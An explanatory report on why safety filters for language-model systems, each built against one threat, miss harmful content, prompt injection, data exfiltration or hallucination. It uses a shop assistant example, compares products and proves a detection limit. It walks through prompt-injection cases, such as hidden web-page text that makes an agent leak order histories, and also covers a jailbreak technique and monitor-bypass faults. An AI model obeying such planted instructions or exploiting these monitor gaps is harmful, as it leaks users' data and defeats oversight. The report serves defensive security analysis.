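# Why a safety filter built for one threat does not cover the others: harmful content, prompt injection, data exfiltration and hallucination in language-model systems

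## What can go wrong in a language-model system, and where does a filter sit?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Companies that offer a model to the public usually wrap it in software that supplies instructions and documents, runs searches or sends messages when the model's output calls for them, and shows the answers to a user. Many of these systems also contain filters, which are components that read some of the system's inputs, outputs or actions and allow, flag or block them. Vendors use the words guardrail, guard and firewall for much the same thing.

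Filters act while a system is running, but some faults start earlier, for instance when someone plants corrupted examples in a model's training data. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists data cleaning and origin tracking as defenses against that problem. It places input filtering and output moderation at deployment, when users and outside text reach the model.

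### One request, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant that can read web pages, look up customer records and send e-mail. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks whether they can still return it and what the manufacturer's warranty covers.

The model's input begins with the system prompt, in which the shop's developer tells the model to answer briefly, help with orders and returns, and never discuss one customer's purchases with another. The customer's message comes next. The software then adds material relevant to the question, in this case the refund policy, the customer's order record and the warranty page from the manufacturer's website. Engineers call this step retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model receives all of this as one run of text. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025)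 attributes many of the security weaknesses of these applications to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel.

The model's output may be an answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a function and its arguments, such as a function for sending e-mail with the address and body to use. The model only writes the request. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which an adapter in the surrounding software turns the request into a real call to an outside service and returns the result to the model for further reasoning. The support assistant is an agent, meaning a language model that calls tools in this way and takes several steps towards a goal. When the loop ends, the software shows the final answer to the customer.

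A filter can stand at each handover on this route.

| Handover | What a filter can read there | What a block still prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's message arrives | The message, perhaps with earlier turns | Any work by the model |
| Retrieval returns documents | Refund policy, order record, warranty page | The text's entry into the prompt |
| The model requests a tool | Function, recipient, content | The action |
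| The tool returns a result | Search results, record fields | The result's entry into the next round |
| The model finishes its answer | The answer, alone or with its sources | Delivery to the customer |

Toolkits divide the route slightly differently. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for a filter-building library, treats a tool call and its result as one stage and adds another for the conversation over several turns. It describes input and output checks as the most common. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents that run on small models, has separate hooks before and after each tool runs. One of its filters uses the later hook to remove personal details from a tool's result before the model reads it.

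A filter's position affects how much computation the system uses as well as how safe it is. *NeuroFilter* (2026) argues for checking the input because a request blocked there uses no computation on a response. A check on the final answer has more text to examine, but by then the system may already have sent the e-mail. The output check can also run at different times. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, places a guard between user and model to check messages in both directions. In one mode, the guard waits for the complete answer before checking it. In streaming mode, it checks each sentence and forwards it immediately, so if a problem only becomes apparent in the fourth sentence, the customer has already read the first three.

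Filters can also do more than block messages. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, an input check can mask sensitive data or rephrase a message and then let it through. Other filters make the model try again. A deployed system can therefore behave quite differently from the same model tested in isolation, as *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* points out.

Two filters at the same handover may still differ in their view, which is the text each one receives. One might receive only the assistant's answer, while another receives the answer and the refund policy. Only the second can check a refund period in the answer against the policy.

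Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* follows an attack past several of these points. A travel-planning agent reads a review site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside server. A scanner first checks the page for jailbreak-style wording and drops the page if it finds any. If the scanner misses the instruction, a monitor checks the agent's own output for a change of goal and halts the run when the agent switches from planning a trip to summarising the chat. In the next step, the data would leave inside a web request. The walk-through lists no separate check for that step, so stopping the leak depends on one of the earlier two having worked. It illustrates intended behaviour and does not measure how often either check succeeds.

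### Four failures of one assistant

The shop's assistant can fail in at least four ways that have little in common.

A user asks a language model for instructions for building a weapon, and the model supplies them. This is an example of **harmful content**, which means a request or answer whose subject a policy forbids. The content is harmful regardless of who asked for it, where the answer went or whether it was accurate, though correct instructions are worse than wrong ones.

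In the second case, the assistant opens the warranty page for the customer with the broken kettle. Someone has hidden an instruction in the page to forward the customer's order history to an outside address, and the assistant follows it. **Prompt injection** is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone without authority to give them. It is indirect when the text arrives in a document, web page or tool result. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV ordering the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. The subject of such an instruction may be perfectly acceptable, as the shop forwards order histories every day when customers ask.

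The third failure is **exfiltration**, the movement of private data to a recipient who should not have it, with or without an attacker. For example, a customer asks for a copy of their own order history, and the assistant sends it to another customer with a similar name. Many security writers use the word more narrowly. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, uses it to mean theft and warns against agents that combine private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. The shop's assistant has all three. This report uses the wider sense because the customer's loss is the same whether or not somebody planned it. Under this definition, one incident can fall under two headings, as when the warranty page caused an injection that led to exfiltration.

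Finally, the assistant tells a customer that the refund period is 60 days when the policy allows 30. This is a **hallucination**, a statement by a model that is false or that its sources do not support. In April 2025, users of the code editor Cursor were logged out when they switched devices, and a support e-mail from "Sam" said this was expected under a new login policy. As Fortune reported, there was no such policy and Sam was a bot. One of Cursor's founders had to correct the claim in public, and according to eWeek, he later explained that a security update had caused the logouts.

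*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, matches the refund example more closely. The airline's chatbot told a bereaved traveller that he could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, while a page on the same website ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the information from both the chatbot and the page, and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model, though the loss would have been the same either way.

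| Failure | Does it need an attacker? | Who is harmed? | What makes it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content: weapon instructions | A user who asks, from malice or curiosity | Mostly people outside the conversation | The subject |
| Prompt injection: the warranty page | Yes, someone who can put text where the assistant will read it | The customer, and the shop | The authority behind the instruction |
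| Exfiltration: the wrong address | No, though an attacker can also cause it | The person whose data it is | The recipient |
| Hallucination: 60 days for 30 | No | The customer who relies on it, or the shop if it must pay | The truth of the statement |

### Jailbreaks and injections

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking because both use wording to make a model do something its developer did not want. A jailbreak is a user's prompt worded to make a model give content it would normally refuse. One technique that NIST describes is to tell the model to open its reply with an affirmative phrase, in the hope that it will then comply. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, whereas on the warranty page the user is the victim of someone else's attack.

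Sources distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection in different ways. *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) separates them by the attacker's goal, which is to get past the model's safety restrictions in a jailbreak and to reach something like the system prompt, personal data or the integrity of the application in an injection. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) says that a jailbreak disguises a malicious prompt as a benign one, while an injection disguises user input as a system-level instruction. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", uses it only for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. Another post from Britain's NCSC uses it for any user input designed to make a model misbehave, including jailbreaks.

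Of these, Willison's distinction is the most useful for thinking about filters because it depends on who has the authority to instruct the model, whereas jailbreaks and injections can share goals and disguises. Hidden text on a web page may copy a jailbreak word for word, but it is still an injection because the page's author has no authority to instruct the shop's assistant. Users are harder to classify because they have only some authority. A customer may tell the assistant which order to look up but may not change the refund policy, so one who types "the new policy is to refund double" is also attempting an injection (a direct one, in NIST's terms). Willison observes that developers who mistake injection for jailbreaking tend to ignore it, because a model that recites a napalm recipe seems to embarrass its vendor rather than them.

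### Scores, thresholds and two error rates

Some filters are plain rules, such as a list of the tools an agent may use. Many others are classifiers, which are programs, here usually trained models, that sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as harmful and harmless. A classifier's raw output is commonly a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose a threshold above which the filter flags the input. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one e-mail 0.99 and another 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, and a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first.

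Two rates describe how well a filter does at a given threshold. Suppose the shop's assistant receives 1,000 messages, of which 20 ask for harmful content and 980 are harmless. The filter flags 18 of the 20 harmful requests and 49 of the 980 harmless messages.

- The **detection rate** is the share of true cases that the filter flags: 18/20, or 90%. Machine-learning papers also call it recall or the true-positive rate.
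- The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags: 49/980, or 5%.

Of the 67 messages the filter flagged, 49, or nearly three in four, were harmless, because harmful messages were rare to begin with. If the shop raises the threshold, the filter might flag only 10 harmless messages, but it might also catch only 14 of the 20 harmful ones. Raising the threshold can only reduce or leave unchanged the share of harmful messages caught and the share of harmless messages flagged. Lowering it does the reverse. Google advises choosing a threshold by the consequences of each kind of error, and a shop that loses a sale with every wrong refusal will choose differently from a bank.

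Settings in published work vary accordingly. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a study of guardrails for agents, ran one of Meta's scanners with a threshold of 0.9 and let text through whenever a scanner failed. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) put a filter called Jev in front of a model with a threshold of 0.50. The model answered 349 of the 520 harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard test set, without the filter and 2 with it. Jev blocked 517 of them, a detection rate of 99.4%. On the 200 harmful prompts in XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones in similar wording, Jev blocked 181, or 90.5%, and the model answered 15. Because Jev's detection rate differed between the test sets at the same threshold, the shop can't use either rate to predict how Jev would perform on its own customers' prompts. Jev also blocked 24 of XSTest's harmless prompts, and the model refused three of the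 harmless prompts that Jev let through.

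## How is safety tooling divided by threat?

Companies that sell filters usually bundle several into one product. The detectors inside are separate, and customers can often switch them on one at a time, though a customer may think of the bundle as a single check on its assistant. The division roughly follows the threats that security groups and public bodies have listed, but the boundaries between threats differ from list to list.

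### Three lists of threats

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of ten risks for applications built on language models. For the latest edition, OWASP (2026) checked its experts' judgement against records of thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection ranked first, disclosure of sensitive information second and misinformation seventh, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP defines prompt injection more broadly than this report does, as any input that changes a model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. This includes input from legitimate users, so the definition would cover many jailbreaks.

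The ranking would be different if it were based on incidents alone. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten, while misinformation is among the most frequent threats in the records. OWASP attributes the low count for injection to companies' strong defenses, which leave few clean cases to reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overestimated the threat. Practitioners' opinion and the incident records agree much more closely on disclosure. A company that bought filters in the order of the ranking would therefore start with prompt injection, which has the weakest public record, and address misinformation late, although it is one of the most common threats.

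Some entries on the list are causes and others are outcomes, so one incident can fall under two of them, as with the warranty page. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the previous edition, describes a scenario in which hidden instructions on a web page make a model insert an image linked to an outside address, which leaks the private conversation.

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists all ten risks, and harmful content is not one of them. Infosecurity Magazine's account mentions harmful content only as one possible result of a prompt injection.

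OWASP's separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), puts hidden prompts that make an assistant leak data under Agent Goal Hijack, so here the injection and the leak share an entry. Leaked credentials come under Identity and Privilege Abuse because they let an agent act beyond its intended scope. The entry closest to misinformation is Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, in which a confident explanation persuades a human operator to approve a harmful action. The shop assistant's false refund period does not fit this entry well because nobody approved anything. It would be closer to another entry, Cascading Failures, if other automated steps relied on the false figure.

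The generative AI profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) names twelve risks and focuses less on attackers. It classes false statements as "confabulation" and puts false or misleading content that spreads at scale under a separate heading, Information Integrity. Jailbreaking appears under Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content, and prompt injection under Information Security. The profile also describes how a model may infer something private about a person by combining several sources, which can harm that person even when the inference is wrong. A wrong inference of this kind falls under both confabulation and privacy.

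| Threat | OWASP, language-model applications (2026) | OWASP, agents (2025) | NIST profile (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | No entry of its own | No entry of its own | Three headings: weapons information; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or abusive content |
| Prompt injection | First | Mainly Agent Goal Hijack | Information Security |
| Disclosure of data | Second | A result of Agent Goal Hijack; leaked credentials under Identity and Privilege Abuse | Data Privacy; trade secrets under Intellectual Property |
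| False statements | Seventh, as Misinformation | Partly Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Confabulation; Information Integrity |

For several of the risks on these lists, a filter is not the main remedy. Excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third on OWASP's 2026 list, means that an agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, and OWASP advises removing some of them. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement, says that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. If he is right, companies can reduce one of the best-supported risks on the list mainly by changing what the agent can do. For unbounded consumption, where excessive use disrupts a service or runs up its costs, OWASP recommends quotas.

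### The six filters in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a set of filters called Amazon Bedrock Guardrails for the models it hosts. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes six of them. One looks for personal data and two look for hallucinations, although the page's title mentions only harmful content. AWS requires a customer's configuration to contain at least one filter, so two companies can both use Bedrock Guardrails and have no filter in common.

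The content filter in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails sorts text and images into six categories: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and "prompt attack". AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that the filter assigns a confidence level to each category and that the customer chooses how strict to be. The first five categories concern the subject or tone of a text, and the filter can look for them in both the user's message and the model's answer. But prompt-attack detection applies only to input, according to *Agentic Data Plane*, a guide to the Bedrock filters from the software company Redpanda. AWS's sample request for setting up this detection also contains only input settings.

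The developer also has to decide which parts of the input this filter should read. A system prompt can look like an attack, because both tell the model how to behave. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* therefore advises developers to put tags around the user's words, so that the filter checks those and not the system prompt. AWS says developers of RAG applications may also want to exclude search results and earlier conversation.

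In the broken kettle example, if the shop's developer tags only the customer's message, the filter never reads the manufacturer's warranty page, which contains the hidden instruction. The developer could submit the page separately, since AWS offers a way to run the filters without running a model, but someone has to build that step because the product doesn't do it automatically.

Two other filters are simpler. "Denied topics" blocks subjects that the customer describes, such as investment advice in a banking application. The word filter blocks exact words or phrases, such as profanity or competitors' names. According to Redpanda, the topic filter works on meaning, so it catches paraphrases and misspellings that an exact match would miss.

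The sensitive-information filter estimates whether text contains details such as social security numbers, dates of birth and addresses. It can also search for a pattern that the customer supplies, such as the format of the shop's order numbers. It can block the whole text or mask only the sensitive part. AWS gives the example of a call centre that needs to remove callers' personal details from its conversation summaries. Masking is the better response there because blocking each summary would make the tool useless. It would not suit a request for weapon instructions, which has no harmless part worth keeping.

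The last two filters deal with hallucination, but they check answers against different reference material. The contextual grounding check compares an answer with a source and with the user's question. It can flag an answer that adds to the source, contradicts it or fails to address the question. The shop could use it to compare "60 days" with its refund policy. The Automated Reasoning check tests an answer against a set of logical rules, so the shop would first have to express the 30-day limit as a rule. According to Redpanda, this check never blocks an answer, and the shop's own software would therefore have to hold the e-mail back.

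AWS also states that none of the product's filters check reasoning blocks, the working text that some models produce before an answer. A company that stores or displays this text can't assume that the sensitive-information filter has cleaned it.

### OpenGuardrails and its second pipeline

Some developers have tried to combine these jobs. In *OpenGuardrails*, Wang and Li (2025) describe their open-source platform as unified. They name harmful content, manipulation of the model (which includes prompt injection and jailbreaks) and data leakage as its three classes of risk, and do not include hallucination. One language model handles the first two classes, and a separate, lighter pipeline finds and masks sensitive information.

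The main model reads a prompt or a response, and its first output token is either "safe" or "unsafe". Before it produces that token, it assigns a raw score to each option. Call the scores $s$ for safe and $u$ for unsafe. The platform converts them into a probability:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{u}}{e^{s}+e^{u}}$$

It flags the text if this probability is at or above a threshold. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If the score for "unsafe" is half a point higher, the probability is about 0.62, so the filter flags the text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Wang and Li let the threshold and the list of forbidden categories change with every request. A creative-writing service could switch off the political category, for example, and a bank could concentrate on fraudulent advice and data leakage.

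Data leakage can therefore also be one of the main model's categories. Wang and Li don't explain why they kept a second pipeline for it, but the reason may be that the main model outputs a probability for the whole message. The platform can use that probability to decide whether to block the message, but to mask the phone number it needs to know which eleven characters to hide.

The evidence for the unified part is also narrower than the description. Wang and Li report F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful. (The shop's filter in the earlier example would score only 41 out of 100, because most of the messages it flagged were harmless.) OpenGuardrails averages 87.1 on English prompts and 88.5 on English responses, compared with 85.1 and 80.5 for the best of the other filters tested. These averages come from benchmarks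 for classifying content as safe or unsafe. Wang and Li also claim leading results in detecting manipulation, but they give no separate score for prompt injection and no score at all for the data pipeline.

Their remarks on competitors should also be read with some care, since their company sells related services. They mark Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, as having no defence against manipulation, but elsewhere in the paper they say that LlamaFirewall, which relies on Prompt Guard 2, is effective against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

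The table sets the parts of the two products side by side.

| Component | Threat | View | Output | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock content filter, five harm categories | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct | User's message or model's answer | Confidence level in each category; block | Skips reasoning blocks, like the other Bedrock filters |
| Bedrock prompt-attack category | Attempts to override the developer's instructions | Input only | Confidence level; block | Needs tags to tell the user's words from the system prompt |
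| Bedrock denied topics | Subjects the customer describes | User's message or model's answer | Block | Covers only the topics the customer has defined |
| Bedrock word filter | Words the customer or AWS lists | User's message or model's answer | Block | Exact matches only |
| Bedrock sensitive-information filter | Personal data and custom patterns | User's message or model's answer | Block or mask | Detection of personal data is probabilistic |
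| Bedrock contextual grounding check | Unsupported or irrelevant answers | Answer, source and question | Flag or block | Output only |
| Bedrock Automated Reasoning check | Answers that break a rule | Answer and logical rules | Findings and suggested corrections | Never blocks, according to Redpanda |
| OpenGuardrails main model | Harmful content and manipulation | Prompt or response | Probability that the text is unsafe | May be vulnerable to targeted attacks, according to Wang and Li |
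| OpenGuardrails data pipeline | Sensitive information | Not specified | Masked text | No separate score |

NVIDIA's library instead groups its checks by the stage at which they run. Developers still have to choose a detector for each stage, and they can more easily notice a stage with no detector than a threat that no detector covers.

### The case for narrow filters

Wang and Li argue roughly that it may be wasteful to run six detectors when one capable model could read everything. They say that small classifiers miss the meaning of complex attacks, and that guard models with 4 billion or fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) struggle with ambiguity and with attacks reworded to avoid detection. Running several models in sequence also adds delay. Their own filter started as a model with 14 billion parameters, which they compressed until it could finish 95% of its checks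 within about 275 milliseconds.

Their results also show how hard it is for one setting to suit everyone, even when the only threat is harmful content. The comparison includes Qwen3Guard, a family of filters with a class for "controversial" material. In strict mode the filter treats this material as unsafe, and in loose mode it treats it as safe. Here are the F1 scores of the largest Qwen3Guard model on two sets of English prompts, with OpenGuardrails alongside:

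| Filter | ToxicChat | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.9 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 82.8 | 76.0 |
| OpenGuardrails | 79.1 | 82.0 |

Switching from strict to loose mode raises the score by 14 points on one set and lowers it by 15 on the other. Both rows use the same model, so the difference comes from where each benchmark's makers drew the line between safe and unsafe. OpenGuardrails scores between the two modes on both sets. It outscores both modes on two of the other four English sets, so a filter with a better-matched policy doesn't always outscore a broad one. But a company that knows its own policy has good reason to want a filter it can fit to that policy, regardless of average scores across the six benchmarks.

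Meta's Llama Guard 3 varies even more in the same comparison, scoring 99.5 on SimpleSafetyTests and 53.8 on ToxicChat. A buyer who saw only the first score would expect a nearly perfect filter for harmful content.

Separate detectors also let a company treat some mistakes as more serious than others. For example, masking a harmless number in an internal summary does less harm than refusing an ordinary customer. AWS lets developers set a different strength for each category of its content filter. Under Wang and Li's decision rule, each request produces one probability and uses one threshold, so a developer who wanted to be strict about weapons and relaxed about insults would apparently need to send the text twice.

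False alarms add up when several narrow filters run together. Suppose the shop runs three filters, each of which wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, and their mistakes are independent. A harmless message will pass all three with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, so the shop would stop about one harmless message in seven. This is a strong reason to switch on only the filters it needs and to set each threshold with the others in mind.

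Combining detectors in one model could reduce that problem and would simplify the software. But even a large model can't check the 60-day claim unless it receives the refund policy.

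## Why does a filter for one threat miss the others?

Missing information, such as the refund policy, is only one of four reasons why a filter can overlook a failure:

1. Its view lacks the fact that separates the failure from ordinary traffic.
2. Its makers trained or prompted it to answer a different question.
3. It sits at a point that the failure does not pass.
4. The only response it has, such as refusing, does not repair the failure.

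Better training can help with the second of these. It can't supply a missing fact, and a short proof shows why.

### When threats and harmless cases look the same

Suppose some of the shop's customers use a budgeting service and ask the assistant to e-mail their order history to it. Then hidden text on the warranty page makes the assistant send a customer's history to the same service without her asking. This e-mail is a leak, but it can be identical, including the address, to one she might have requested, so a filter that checks only the e-mail cannot distinguish the two.

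The refund sentence has the same problem. "You have 60 days to return the kettle" is false while the policy allows 30. If the shop extends the period to 60 days for Christmas, the sentence becomes true without any change in its wording.

Statisticians have a measure of how far two kinds of case differ, called the total variation distance. Let $v$ stand for a possible view, such as the full text of one e-mail. Let $P(v)$ be the probability of that view among threat cases and $Q(v)$ its probability among harmless ones. For any set $A$ of views, $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$ are the shares of threat cases and harmless cases that fall in it. The total variation distance is the largest gap between those shares that any set can produce:

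$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{A}\,|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_{v}|P(v)-Q(v)|$$

The distance is 0 when every view is equally likely in both kinds of case, and 1 when no view ever occurs in both.

Now take any filter, and let $f(v)$ be the probability that it flags view $v$. For most filters this is simply 0 or 1, but the proof also covers filters that act partly at random. The detection rate is $D=\sum_v f(v)P(v)$ and the false-positive rate is $F=\sum_v f(v)Q(v)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

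$$D-F=\sum_{v} f(v)\,[P(v)-Q(v)]\;\le\sum_{v:\,P(v)>Q(v)}[P(v)-Q(v)]=\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The inequality holds because $f(v)$ is at most 1 where the bracket is positive and at least 0 where it is negative. The sum on the right is the gap for the set of views that are more common among threats, and no other set has a larger gap.

This standard result is also used outside research on filters. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses it to bound what a privacy attack can achieve, and *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies it to software that tries to detect AI-written student work.

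For example, a filter might check only whether an e-mail goes to an address outside the shop's customer list. If 70% of leaks and 40% of proper e-mails go to outside addresses, the distance is 0.3. Flagging every outside address catches 70% of leaks and wrongly flags 40% of proper e-mails, and this difference of 30 percentage points is the largest the bound allows. Under the bound, a filter that catches 90% of leaks must wrongly flag at least 60% of proper e-mails. The actual figure here is 80%, because the filter can catch the remaining leaks only by flagging listed addresses at random.

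If the distance is 0, the detection rate equals the false-positive rate for every possible filter. Changing the threshold moves both rates together. More training changes $f$ but not $P$ or $Q$. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a more exact version that gives the lowest possible false-positive rate for each miss rate. The limit also applies to any combination of filters that work from the same information, so if the proper and improper e-mails are identical, the shop would gain nothing by buying five e-mail scanners from five vendors.

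Extra information can lift the limit if it differs between the two kinds of case. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested this in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, using programs that AI agents had written to play the arcade game Seaquest. The programs contained checks meant to raise an alarm when something went wrong. After the researchers changed the game's rules, these checks missed 52% of the resulting failures, and no alarm threshold made them usable. The researchers then added checks on other measurements in the game's records, without changing the programs. Measurements related to the failures cut the misses to about 4%, while unrelated ones left them at 50%.

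Ray's own experiment is closer to the shop's e-mail problem. It uses 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents. Each call appears in two versions with the same action and instruction. In the first, the instruction comes from the user. In the second, it comes from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted it. Ray measured how often a judge model rated the second, unauthorised version as riskier, counting a tie as half. A judge that reads only the action must score 0.5, the same as guessing.

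When shown the source of the instruction, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.967, one with 3 billion scored 0.561, and one with half a billion stayed at 0.5. The correct answer in this test depends on provenance, the record of where a piece of text came from and what authority it carries. All three models had this record, but only the largest used it well, so a filter may need both more context and a more capable model.

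Real traffic is rarely as well matched as Ray's pairs. Many leaks will contain an odd address or phrase that lets a filter do better than guessing. But someone who writes an injection can choose its wording, and has good reason to make the resulting e-mail look like the shop's usual e-mails.

### When the filter answers another question

A filter may also miss a failure even when it receives all the text it needs, because it was built to detect something else. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), a study of the filter Jev, gives each detector a separate task. The injection detector checks untrusted text for attempts to override or redirect the original task. The jailbreak detector checks inputs for attempts to get past a model's safeguards to obtain unsafe content. The harmful-content detector checks for text that gives real help with harmful behaviour.

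If all three detectors read the warranty page with its instruction to forward the order history, the first should flag it, and the other two would be correct to let it through.

A filter that learns from examples has no written definition of what it detects, and its name can be misleading. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three injection detectors on a harmlessly worded instruction inside a longer document, which is roughly what the warranty page contains. The two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 scored it 0.005 and 0.003 out of 1. Their scores rose with the harmfulness of the instruction and hardly depended on where it appeared, so they seem to have learned to detect something close to harmful content, although Meta built them to detect attacks. ProtectAI's detector failed in another way, scoring the same instruction 0.523 on its own but only 0.070 inside the document.

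A filter built for one threat usually catches some cases of another, because the things they check for overlap. In one of Ray's tests, the content filter Llama Guard 3 flagged 54% of the injected instructions, though the test had only 35 of them.

### When the failure takes another route

If an assistant leaks a shop's order history through a tool call, a filter on the final answer receives only a polite message about a kettle. It would pass that message even if it were designed to detect data leaks and had every relevant document, because the order history isn't in the message.

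Developers can usually see this gap on a diagram of the system, but other gaps are buried in the software. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, confirmed 18 faults in 11 groups of projects for building language-model applications by running the versions from before and after each repair. In one type, which accounted for four of the faults, a monitor inspects text messages while an image, a newer kind of request or a streamed answer takes another path. In another type, the monitor reads a harmless text field while the real tool call is in a separate field.

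One fault in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library let text through even after the filter had found a forbidden pattern in it. The filter reported the match, but the software had no step that then blocked the text.

Liao chose 18 cases that were feasible to reproduce, so we can't infer from them how common such faults are. But a team could easily overlook one, since the software's ordinary tests passed with the fault present in all five cases where Liao checked this. Liao instead proposes sending a known marker along the suspect route and nowhere else, then checking that the monitor reads it and, where the filter should act, that it does.

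### When blocking does not help

When a user asks for weapon instructions, refusing solves the problem because the harm is in the answer. But a customer who asks how long she has to return a broken kettle needs the correct refund period, and a filter that can only block answers cannot provide it.

Ray describes a rule that a filter cannot enforce if it can only allow or block actions, even if it makes no errors about what has happened so far. The rule requires every payment to be followed eventually by a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the filter has to decide at once. If it allows the payment, the money is gone and the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it also stops payments that would have been confirmed. A component that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived would avoid this problem.

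Blocking a tool call can also change what an agent does next. Ray ran an agent through 389 tasks with planted instructions, once without a filter and once with a filter on its tool calls. In 34 tasks the attack succeeded only without the filter, and in 5 it succeeded only with it. Ray attributes the five to blocks that changed the agent's later steps and led it into another attack. Some of them may be due to chance, since successful attacks without a filter fell from 45 to 38 when Ray repeated these tasks. In a larger run, the filter blocked 78% of tool calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25% to 18%.

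### Four filters and the assistant's four failures

Suppose the shop installs four filters, and each detects its own threat without error. The content filter checks the customer's message and the final answer, and the injection filter checks the message and any retrieved pages. The sensitive-data filter looks for personal details in final answers and outgoing e-mails. The groundedness check compares the final answer with the refund policy and the order record.

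The words in brackets give the main cause of each miss.

| Failure | Content filter | Injection filter | Sensitive-data filter | Groundedness check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives weapon instructions | Catches | Misses: the user asks openly and overrides nothing (question) | Misses: no personal details (question) | Flags the answer, but only because the shop's documents don't cover weapons |
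| The warranty page makes the assistant send an order history outside | Misses: order histories are a permitted subject (question) | Catches | Can't separate it from an order history that the customer requested (view) | Misses: it reads the answer about the kettle and never the e-mail (place) |
| The assistant sends an order history to the wrong customer | Misses: permitted subject (question) | Misses: nobody planted an instruction (question) | Can't separate it from a correctly addressed one (view) | Misses: it never reads the e-mail (place) |
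| The answer says 60 days and the policy says 30 | Misses: refunds are a permitted subject (question) | Misses: no instruction (question) | Misses: no personal details (question) | Catches, though a block leaves the customer without the right figure (response) |

The sensitive-data filter's column is the most surprising, because data leaks seem like the threat it should handle best. It detects personal details in both misdirected e-mails, but also in every proper order history, so its detection rate and false-positive rate for e-mails of this kind are both 100%. The shop can switch the filter off for order histories or stop sending them. To separate misdirected e-mails from proper ones, the filter would need information about whose data the e-mail contains, whose address it is going to and who asked for it.

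As a result, none of the four filters can detect that the order history is going to the wrong customer, even though each works exactly as designed.

The groundedness check flags the weapon instructions only because the retrieved pages don't contain them. If one of the pages did, the check would pass the instructions as well-supported.

Several cells have more than one cause, so fixing only one may not help. For example, the content filter doesn't read the warranty page. The shop could easily change that, but the filter still wouldn't flag the page, because an order history is an acceptable subject.

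### Blind or inaccurate?

A low detection rate can mean that a filter lacked the information it needed or that it used the information badly. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, ran an experiment that separates these two causes. They gave three guards 100 harmful requests as ordinary text. Then they presented the same requests as images, with one fixed sentence in the text field asking the model to answer the question in the image. Two of the guards, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, read only text. The third, GuardReasoner-VL, reads both text and images.

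The researchers did the same with harmless requests, some of them everyday ones and others from a set chosen because filters tend to block them by mistake. The table shows how many out of 100 each guard blocked.

| Guard | Form of the request | Harmful | Harmless but difficult | Harmless and ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| WildGuard | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 |
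| Llama Guard 3 | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 99 | 81 | 11 |

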